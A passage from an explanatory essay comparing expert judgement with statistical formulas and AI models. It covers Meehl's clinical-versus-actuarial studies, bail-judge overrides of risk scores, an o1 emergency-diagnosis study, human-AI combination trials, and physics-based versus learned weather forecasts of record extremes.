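The eight studies in which clinicians outperformed the formula had no obvious feature in common, though Grove's team had hoped to find fields where experts do better. Grove and Meehl think the most likely explanation is chance combined with the clinicians' extra information. In most of the 136 studies, the clinician had all the data the formula used and more, and the formula never had more data than the clinician.

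Dawes and colleagues looked at two medical studies in which doctors did better than formulas. In one, a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score used in intensive care. The specialist had taken each patient's history, examined the patient and reviewed the tests and X-rays. In the other, doctors who had seen the patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. In both studies, the doctors may have noticed useful information that was not entered into the formula.

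Such a result gives a hospital a good reason to keep doctors examining patients, but it doesn't show that the doctor combined the evidence better, because a formula with the same observations might have done even better. A later version of the intensive-care score, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

### Why a copy of a judge can beat the judge

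Formulas can outperform experts even when they are built only from the experts' own judgements. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to that psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. These formulas generally predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they modelled.

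The main reason is consistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may judge the same profile differently on different days, but the formula always gives it the same answer. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use an equation that separates this effect from the judge's knowledge. The correlation between a judge's answers and the true outcomes is

r = G Rₛ Rₑ + C √(1 − Rₛ²) √(1 − Rₑ²)

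| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the evidence predicts the outcome | 0.6 |
| Rₛ | How closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's answers | 0.8 |
| G | Correlation between those two sums | 0.7 |
| C | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0 |

In the example, the judge's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.34. The formula that imitates the judge has an accuracy of G × Rₑ, or 0.42, because it applies the judge's weights consistently. But some of the judge's departures from a simple sum may reflect insight, such as recognizing a combination of symptoms that a sum cannot represent. If C is 0.2, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.43, slightly higher than the formula's.

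Dawes and colleagues say research has consistently found that such departures are unrelated to accuracy. Kaufmann and Wittmann's results are less uniform. Across their 39 tasks in medicine, business, education and psychology, the copy did better in 28, the judge in 10, and one was a tie. The median gain in correlation was only 0.04. For nine doctors who estimated the probability of coronary artery disease from five items, it was 0.07. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain depends on the field or on whether the judges are experts.

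A formula of this kind needs no record of outcomes, so it can help where outcomes are rare or take years to appear. A driving system that learns from many good drivers may benefit in the same way, by averaging out their occasional lapses. Neither the formula nor the driving system would correct a mistake that the experts make every time.

### Recht's derivation

Recht argues that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition", because of how researchers score the contest. Suppose someone makes a prediction p for each of N people. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let S(p, y) be the score for one prediction. Now group together everyone whose recorded data x are the same. If a group has nₓ people, and the event happens to a share qₓ of them, the average score is

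Σₓ (nₓ / N) [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

Everyone in a group gets the same prediction pₓ, since the data don't distinguish between them. The expression in brackets depends only on that prediction, the scoring rule and the group's rate qₓ. Once someone has chosen the scoring rule, the rate alone therefore determines the best prediction. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

The Brier score, which penalises a prediction by (p − y)², is an example. The expression in brackets becomes

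(pₓ − qₓ)² + qₓ(1 − qₓ)

The average squared difference between prediction and outcome, used here as the penalty, is smallest when the prediction equals the group's rate. In Burgess's lowest group, where 76% violated parole, predicting 76% for each man gives an average penalty of 0.182. Suppose a psychiatrist with the same information is right on average but guesses 20 points too high for some men and 20 points too low for others, at random. This inconsistency raises the average penalty by 0.2², to 0.222. Goldberg's formulas removed this kind of error.

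A psychiatrist may know something useful that is not in the record, such as which men have a job waiting. But once that fact is recorded, it divides the group in two, and the best prediction for each man is the rate in his new group. Meehl similarly replied to clinicians who said that a particular case was different that researchers should count how often they are right when they say so. His famous example of such a case is a man who goes to the cinema almost every Friday but has just broken his leg. The example does not show whether people can recognise such cases.

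The derivation is correct, but "almost by definition" overstates what it proves. A real formula has to estimate the rates from past cases, because nobody knows them in advance. Burgess's 21 factors have 2²¹ possible combinations, or about two million, and he had at most 3,000 men, so nearly all the combinations had no cases. He treated men with the same number of favourable factors as alike, which was an assumption he could not read off the past rates. If that assumption was poor, or if the kind of people on parole changed, the formula could do worse than a good psychiatrist. The derivation shows only that nobody can beat a perfect table of rates with the same data, so the evidence that imperfect formulas usually beat experts too comes from the studies.

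### Do patients care about averages?

Recht also doubts that an average is always the right standard. He writes that for someone affected by a decision, "the impact on the individual is more important than the impact ...". The psychologist Gordon Allport had made a stronger objection in 1942. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because his future depends on his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to arguments of this kind in 1952 by asking how doctors could learn from past patients if every patient is unique.

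Hill's reply seems right as far as it goes. If 2% of similar patients die at one hospital and 4% at another, a patient should prefer the first, even though he will be treated only once. Before the outcome is known, the average for people like him is the best guide he has to his own chances. A better average therefore benefits individual patients, not only the officials who count them.

But patients and prisoners also want things that this average leaves out. Some are easy to include by changing the scoring rule, for example by penalizing a missed heart attack more than a needless night in hospital. Fairness between groups is harder to include because it depends on how errors are spread across people, not on the score of any one prediction. A prisoner may also want a decision that responds to his conduct. Of the three items in the Pennsylvania formula, he could still control only whether he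 broke prison rules. People often want someone to listen to their reasons too, whether or not this improves the prediction.

These are good reasons to limit what a formula decides, but they don't show that experts do better on the same points. A judge with full discretion can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and hoped that his count would be fairer and less political than the people using it.

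### Measuring and combining are different jobs

The studies give strong reason to doubt experts who combine evidence unaided, but much less reason to doubt expert knowledge of what to measure, because most of the winning formulas relied on it. According to Grove and Meehl, expert opinion determined which of Burgess's factors were favourable, though Burgess's table suggests that the data helped determine this.

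In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff rated the evidence and a formula combined it. Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Staff rated the items from the patient's history and an examination. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were highly interpretive judgements about character. Wittman also set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the right category of outcome about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists' own predictions. Knowing the psychiatrists' predictions may have influenced the staff who assessed the results, but that would have favoured the psychiatrists.

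Like HEART, the scale contained a lot of expert knowledge. It replaced only the last step, in which a person combines 30 impressions into one forecast.

The studies provide only weak evidence on whether people or data should supply the formula. In Grove's review, formulas with fitted weights did best and plain sums did less well, which favours some learning from data. A general model that reads the whole record may not need experts to choose the variables.

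### Open-ended diagnosis

A language model does not fit neatly into Meehl's comparison. Grove and Meehl define a mechanical procedure as one that gives exactly reproducible predictions, while a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It has also learned mostly from text rather than from a table of patients and outcomes. We therefore cannot assume that the older results apply to language models, which have to be tested against doctors directly.

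*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared a model with doctors on the kind of open-ended question that Meehl had left to clinicians, which is what is wrong with a patient. The team gave the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital to o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and to two experienced doctors. For each of three points in a patient's stay, the model and each doctor listed possible diagnoses using only the text available at that point.

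*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail. At triage, the record contained a nurse's notes, vital signs and presumptive diagnosis. The doctors and the model could each list up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors worked out the final diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits, and graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The team put all the lists into the same format, and the graders could rarely tell which came from the model. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

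| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about 51 patients, the first doctor was right about 42, and the second was right about 38. By admission, the model's lead over the first doctor had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. The graders initially gave the same mark to just 54% of lists, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

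In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things), Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, points out that both doctors compared with the AI specialised in internal medicine. They fell behind at the stages emergency doctors normally handle and caught up at admission, which is part of an internist's job. This is a serious objection to headlines about AI beating emergency doctors, and two doctors would be a small sample of any specialty. It does less to weaken the narrower finding that a general model can match or beat trained doctors given the same text.

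Panthagani's other main objection is to the study's score. An emergency doctor's first task is to find conditions that could kill the patient, so her list will include some unlikely but deadly ones. Suppose the last place on a list could go to a harmless condition with a probability of 6% or a deadly one with a probability of 1%. The score favours the harmless condition, but the doctor should list the deadly one if leaving it out would be more than six times as bad as leaving out the harmless one. The choice of score therefore determines which list is best, which illustrates Recht's point.

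Another of the paper's experiments came closer to measuring this. In 18 teaching cases, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that doctors must not miss, not significantly more than the doctors did. The study therefore shows an advantage in naming the likely diagnosis, but not in catching the most dangerous ones.

allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a letter to *Science*, objects that several of the scores reward long answers. On five cases about managing patients, the model scored 89% and doctors using conventional resources 34%. One question on the marking scheme had 22 items that could earn points, with no deduction for needless tests. The doctors' answers also came from an earlier study. These objections weaken the 89% figure considerably. They apply less to the emergency patients, because everyone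 had the same limit of five diagnoses and the same graders.

In the experiment closest to Meehl's original question, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's estimates of the chance of disease, before and after a test result, with estimates that 553 American practitioners had made. The practitioners' estimates varied much more than the model's, and after the test result the model was substantially more accurate about a possible case of cardiac ischaemia. Consistency may be part of the model's advantage, as it was for Goldberg's formulas. According to the letter, though, both the model and the practitioners overestimated the probability of uncommon conditions.

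In all of these experiments, the model worked only from text, including notes that nurses and doctors had written. It did not see how distressed a patient looked, examine anyone or decide which tests to order. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model fails. Its errors could be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, for example. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh adds that a good list of diagnoses is not the same as better care. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and want trials with real patients.

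The hospital had also admitted all 76 patients, so the study couldn't test decisions about who could safely go home, which the HEART score is designed to guide. But o1 is two years old, and much stronger models have followed it. Open-ended diagnosis from a written record no longer looks like a task that only clinicians can do. No list or rule from emergency medicine constrained the model, so the study didn't test whether one would have helped. A hospital could, for instance, let the model rank the likely causes of chest pain and still require staff to rule out a fixed list of deadly ones.

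## Can people tell when the formula does not apply?

Formulas usually predict better than experts on average, but a formula can still be obviously wrong about one person. In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula that uses only a professor's past Fridays gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that he has broken his leg would put the chance near zero. Cases like this are the best argument for letting people override formulas, because no designer can list in advance every fact that might matter.

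### The case for expert discretion

Gordon Allport objected to statistical tables, arguing that a delinquent's future depends on his own life. Even a weak form of this objection supports discretion. An 80% reoffending rate is an average over people who differ. If an interviewer could identify half of those who will not reoffend, without wrongly picking anyone else, her predictions would be right 90% of the time instead of 80%.

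The psychologist Gary Klein has studied experts who seem to notice what others miss. He describes some of them in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors of intuition. Experienced fire commanders usually consider only one plan. They recognise the kind of fire, imagine carrying out the plan that comes to mind, and change it if they foresee a problem. They can also spot signs that a house is about to collapse.

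Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the cues they used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula that relied on published knowledge would therefore have lacked some of the nurses' best evidence.

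These studies show that expertise exists, but they rarely compare the expert with a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and a record of success. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that a commander can be the best in the city and still do worse than a formula with the same information.

Meehl's reply was to count how often clinicians are right when they claim an exception. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust went further, concluding that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. A broken leg is rare, anyone can verify it, and it makes the outcome almost certain. Most of the exceptions that clinicians claim are much less clear. For example, a parole officer may find a prisoner unusually sincere, but others may not see it, and it may have little to do with reoffending.

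### How often an override has to be right

For a yes-or-no prediction, overriding the formula means giving the opposite answer, so the person is right exactly when the formula is wrong. Let A be the formula's accuracy over all cases, k the share of cases that a person overrides, and q the formula's accuracy in those cases. The accuracy after the overrides is

A + k(1 − 2q)

Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person overrides ten.

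| How she chooses the ten cases | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (formula right in 80% of them) | 8 | 2 | 74% |
| No better than even (formula right in 50%) | 5 | 5 | 80% |
| With some skill (formula right in 30%) | 3 | 7 | 84% |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides improve decisions only in cases where the formula is wrong more often than right. Such cases get harder to find as formulas improve. The error rate among overridden cases must be more than two and a half times the formula's overall error rate if the formula is 80% accurate, and more than ten times if it is 95% accurate.

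A person who spots every real exception to a formula can still lower accuracy by seeing exceptions where there are none. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are real exceptions, in which the formula is always wrong, and that the formula is right in 80% of the rest. A clinician spots all ten but also sees exceptions in 40 ordinary cases. She gains ten right answers from the real exceptions. Among the other 40, she turns 32 right answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones. Overall accuracy falls from 79.2% to 77.8%. At the same rates, she would improve on the formula only if she saw no more than 16 false exceptions.

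When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the break-even point shifts differently for each kind of override. If a missed heart attack is 20 times as bad as a needless hospital stay, a doctor should keep any patient whose risk of a heart attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. She can be right to keep a patient whom the formula would send home, even if the patient will probably be fine. To send home a patient whom the formula would keep, she should be about 95% sure that the patient isn't having a heart attack.

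By this test, the American doctors who admitted some patients with low HEART scores may have chosen well. Of those patients, 1.90% had an event, so admission was worthwhile if it prevented the harm and a miss was at least 52 times as bad as a needless stay. Most emergency doctors want a miss rate that implies a miss is about 99 times as bad.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Bail is a good test of overrides because American judges make many of them and, in some places, the law gives judges one narrow aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges had to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A simple points score recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12%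 of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

The researchers could not count good and bad overrides directly, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had gone free. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who overrode the score only because she was more lenient would have matched the algorithm exactly.

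About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues' later version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same split.

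A rough calculation shows how judges can do worse than chance at choosing whom to detain. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that about 147 would have committed misconduct if all 1,000 had been released. The 170 detained defendants would therefore have added only 15 cases, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among those released. The estimate of 147 could easily be off by ten or twenty, so the detained group may have been as risky as the released group. Even then, a system meant to detain the riskiest people would have done no better than chance.

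The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that the results arose because the judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violent crime. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

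Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. Few judges were clearly better than the algorithm, so the "high-skill" group included everyone except those almost certain to be worse. The two groups overrode the algorithm's score about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

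The better and weaker judges differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk people. The added detentions did not detectably lower the misconduct rate among those they released.

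The researchers also modeled each group's decisions using the same facts as the algorithm, much as Goldberg had done for his psychologists. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the weaker judges' departures from the model were mostly noise. Some people's departures from a formula therefore contain insight, but neither a judge's experience nor how often she overrides the formula can be used to identify those people.

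### Hiring managers and doctors who depart from advice

In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar pattern in hiring. They studied 15 companies that used a job test to recruit for low-skilled service work, and judged the hires by how long they stayed. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. This counts against the idea that the managers who made the most exceptions had the most useful extra knowledge. Because it is a pattern across managers, it does not show that each exception was a mistake.

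The medical evidence is more mixed. Another study that Angelova and colleagues cite found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. They may know something the guidelines leave out, or they may be overconfident, as the bail judges were.

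### Child-welfare staff who caught faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the most encouraging field study, examined the effects of a software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score staff saw was sometimes too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 hotline reports from before and after the score was introduced.

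Staff did not simply follow the number on the screen. The table covers calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases in which the county then offered services |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct, or higher than it should have been | About 30% | 15% |

When the correct score was high enough for the rules to require an investigation, staff were about as likely to investigate however low the displayed score was. They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, and clearly did so only at the top of the scale. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate calls with the highest scores. They investigated 66% of the calls marked as needing this approval, and 57% of those marked only because of the fault.

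The study is limited because most of the errors were small and the "correct" score was itself only a prediction. Some records also changed between the call and the recalculation, for example when investigators identified a different person as the abuser. This later information could have made the recalculated score agree better with what staff had done, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered less than the zeros.

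The staff had an advantage over the bail judges. They had heard the call and could look up a family's real history in the county's data system. A wrong zero in a database is much like a broken leg, because anyone can verify it by checking the original record. The bail judges generally had the same risk factors as their algorithm, correctly entered, and had to look for exceptions in the defendants themselves. The two studies are therefore compatible. People seem to be better at noticing that a formula's inputs are wrong than at improving on its prediction when the inputs are right.

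The Allegheny study also does not show that staff and score together did better than the score alone would have. Among the calls that staff chose to investigate, the share leading to a new offer of services rose from 18% before the tool to 21% afterwards, but this compares staff using the score with staff working unaided.

### Human-AI combinations

A person and a model that make different mistakes could do better together than either does alone. Suppose a model is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 70%, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 24% of cases and only the doctor in 14%, so they disagree in 38%. Someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right 94% of the time. But the doctor has to choose, and if she picks the right answer in fewer than 63% of the disagreements, the pair will do worse than the model alone.

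Experiments suggest that people often fail to recognize when the formula does not apply. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust their own answer. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so there are now more tasks where human changes tend to do harm.

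A recent trial found that doctors relied too heavily on a model that was often wrong. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a medical language model approved in the European Union.

| | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
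|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the model | 33.3% | 49.2% |
| Doctors with their usual resources | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Model alone | 33.3% | 47.6% |

Neither difference between the two groups of doctors was statistically significant. The doctors with the model took 94 seconds per case on average, compared with 206 for the others. Before consulting the model, they were right in 22% of cases and rated their confidence at 39%. Afterwards they were right in 33% and rated their confidence at 57%, so their confidence rose by 18 percentage points and their accuracy by only 11.

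The investigators found substantial over-reliance on the model and little under-reliance. Doctors using the model performed almost the same as the model alone, which is consistent with that finding. But the trial used only three cases, all of uncommon diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. It provides little evidence about specialists who work with a model every day.

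### When to trust intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. In their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition, no more mysterious than seeing that a friend looks tired. It can develop only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice and prompt, clear feedback.

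A nurse on a neonatal ward can see early signs of infection, and within a day or two she finds out whether the baby was ill. A bail judge has less reliable signs, because whether someone misses a court date depends partly on events after the hearing. She also gets less feedback, since she can never learn what a person she detained would have done. The feedback she does get may be a single shocking case, which is the kind of feedback that misled the weaker judges in the bail study.

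Feedback can even mislead people. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, because he infected them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. Overriding a formula can mislead a doctor in a similar but milder way. If she admits low-risk patients, some of them will receive stents, and she may take each stent as proof that she was right.

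Experts also cannot rely on how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Confidence comes largely from how well the evidence fits together, so weak evidence that fits together well can still make an expert feel sure.

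Few professions have uniformly good or bad intuition. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, listed livestock judges and test pilots among the experts who perform well, and court judges and personnel selectors among those who perform poorly. Nurses and doctors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks and not at others. A hospital should therefore ask which kinds of exceptions its doctors spot well, rather than whether to trust doctors in general.

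### Recording and scoring overrides

The evidence supports letting people override a formula, provided that someone tracks the results. The record should include at least the formula's recommendation, the person's decision, the reason for it and the outcome. Without the reason, nobody can tell whether the person relied on a verified fact or a vague impression.

It is hard to measure how well one person overrides a formula, because it takes many cases. If the formula would have been wrong in 60 of someone's 100 overrides, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so she might have no skill at all. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, but the researchers still could not reliably classify every judge. An emergency doctor who sees 64 patients a year with low HEART scores, and overrides the score as often as the American doctors did, would make about four overrides a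 year, so she would need 25 years to reach 100.

Hospitals can learn faster by pooling overrides made for the same reason across many doctors. Suppose doctors in a hospital network admitted 300 patients with low scores because the patients were taking a certain cancer drug, and 12 of them, or 4%, had an event. The network should add the drug to the score. If doctors admitted 400 others because they seemed anxious, and one had an event, the network can tell doctors to stop using that reason. A reason that comes up only three times in ten years may be a real broken-leg case, so doctors should keep their discretion there.

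Turning a recurring exception into an input applies Meehl's answer to the claim that a case is different, and it preserves what one expert noticed. The researchers who interviewed the neonatal nurses did something similar when they turned the nurses' cues into a training programme, and a hospital could also add such cues to a score. The harder problem is that an override often changes what anyone can observe afterwards. When courts assign cases at random, as the court in the bail study nearly did, researchers can at least compare judges fairly.

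Official records also miss many overrides. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States. In Virginia, an officer who openly overrides the risk score has to give the court a written reason. But officers can also change the result by how they fill in the form. One question is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and an officer told Riley that he did not care whether the work was on the books. His reading may be fairer than the official one, but the records don't show that he used it. If designers make formal overrides too burdensome, officers will probably make more of these hidden ones, and the record will then make the formula look better or worse than it is.

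People also need to keep the skill that makes their overrides useful. Recht lists the erosion of expertise as a drawback of algorithmic advice. The Allegheny staff had all learned to screen calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff trained with the score would have caught its errors. As a precaution, staff can write down their own judgement before they see the score, at least in a sample of cases. This keeps them in practice and shows how often seeing the score improves their decisions.

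### Models that read free text

A conventional formula misses the broken leg because it has no input for one. A language model that reads the patient's notes has that information if a nurse has written that the leg is in plaster. The model may also have learned from other text what a plaster cast prevents people from doing, even if no patient in its training records had one. The traditional argument for overrides is therefore much weaker when somebody has written down the decisive fact.

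The bail study offers indirect evidence that people often write down the information a formula leaves out. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so much of what the better judges used and the algorithm ignored was probably in that report. The reports could mention homelessness, signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. A language model could read all of this, but it would also read the defendant's race and address. A model that had learned to imitate past decisions might also repeat the weaker judges' mistakes.

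There is much less direct evidence on rare, decisive facts. The o1 model outperformed two doctors on average across 76 emergency records, but a model can get a good average from ordinary cases. A more informative experiment would add a decisive fact to some records and a striking but irrelevant one to others. A good model would change its prediction only for the first group. Models may well make too many exceptions, as clinicians do, so hospitals should count a model's departures from a tested formula the same way as a doctor's.

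Any model that works from the record will miss some broken legs. The neonatal nurses could not at first put their cues into words, so they could hardly have charted them. A model also could not have detected Allegheny's false zeros if those were the only figures it received. In both situations, a person who can see the patient or the original file has information the model lacks, and the most useful thing she can do is enter it and let the model predict again.

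## Do physical laws forecast better than learned models when records break?

People who override a formula usually rely on a fact that it lacks. But a model can also go wrong because a case is more extreme than any it learned from, and expert theory might help then. Weather is the best available test of this because meteorologists have well-tested equations for the atmosphere, learned models now forecast without them, and anyone can score both daily on the same events.

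### How each kind of model makes a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs HRES, widely seen as the leading physics-based weather model. The centre first estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with an earlier forecast. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km wide, stacked in 137 layers. It uses the equations for moving air and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation until the forecast covers ten days. Clouds and other processes too small for the boxes are represented by approximate rules, which scientists tune by hand.

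GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, contains none of these equations. Its developers trained a neural network on four decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. The network uses recent weather to predict the weather six hours later, then uses that prediction as input for the next six hours. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, also chain predictions. GraphCast has 5,417 lines of code, compared with 376,578 for one American physics-based model, according to *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023).

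The same paper introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google. If x is the state of the atmosphere, NeuralGCM calculates its rate of change as

dx/dt = D(x) + N(x)

D consists of the usual equations for large-scale movements of air and heat. N is a neural network that replaces the hand-tuned rules for estimating the effects of clouds, radiation and rain within each vertical column of air. A solver adds the two, advances the simulated atmosphere by one time step and repeats. To train the network, the researchers used the whole model to make forecasts, at first six hours long and eventually five days, compared them with ERA5 and adjusted the network to reduce the error. The network therefore learned to work with the equations, which stayed fixed.

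### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi over land in 2020, and repeated most of the comparison for 2018. It counted a record whenever the value at a grid point passed every value for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though one heatwave can produce many records at neighbouring points.

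Over all days in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three learned models at almost every lead time (the time between the forecast and the weather it describes). Its advantage was largest in the first five days. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones.

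The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record fell, as they would if the forecasts stopped near the old record. With a record of 40 °C, a model that never forecast anything higher would be 1 degree too low on a 41 °C day and 3 degrees too low on a 43 °C day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned models have a soft cap of this kind because they depend on past weather, whereas the equations in HRES apply at 43 °C just as they do at 39 °C. Erich Fischer, a co-author, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly, as Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

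### Why a forecast of the average misses records

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison is unfair. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, including its extremes.

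Suppose the record is 40 °C and the temperature each day is either 36 °C or 42 °C. In 100 days, a physical model forecasts 42 °C ten times and is right six times. It forecasts 36 °C on the other 90 days, four of which reach 42 °C. Someone who knows this history could replace each forecast with the average outcome that follows it. That average is 39.6 °C after a forecast of 42 °C, and about 36.3 °C after a forecast of 36 °C.

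| | Physical forecast | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on all 100 days | 1.7 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Typical error on the ten record days | 3.8 °C | 4.1 °C |
| Number of records forecast | 10 | 0 |

The averaged forecast uses the same information and is better overall, but it is worse on records and never predicts one. Anyone who knew that a forecast of 39.6 °C meant a 60% chance of a record could give equally good warnings from it. So the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found could arise without any failure to extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average can underpredict by more as researchers select more extreme days, so growing errors do not prove that a cap exists.

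Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also compared HRES with GraphCast only where both had forecast a record, and they raised and lowered the forecasts to trade missed records against false alarms. HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for temperature, which model did better depended on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth, even for heat records that both models had forecast.

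### Scoring forecasts of rare events

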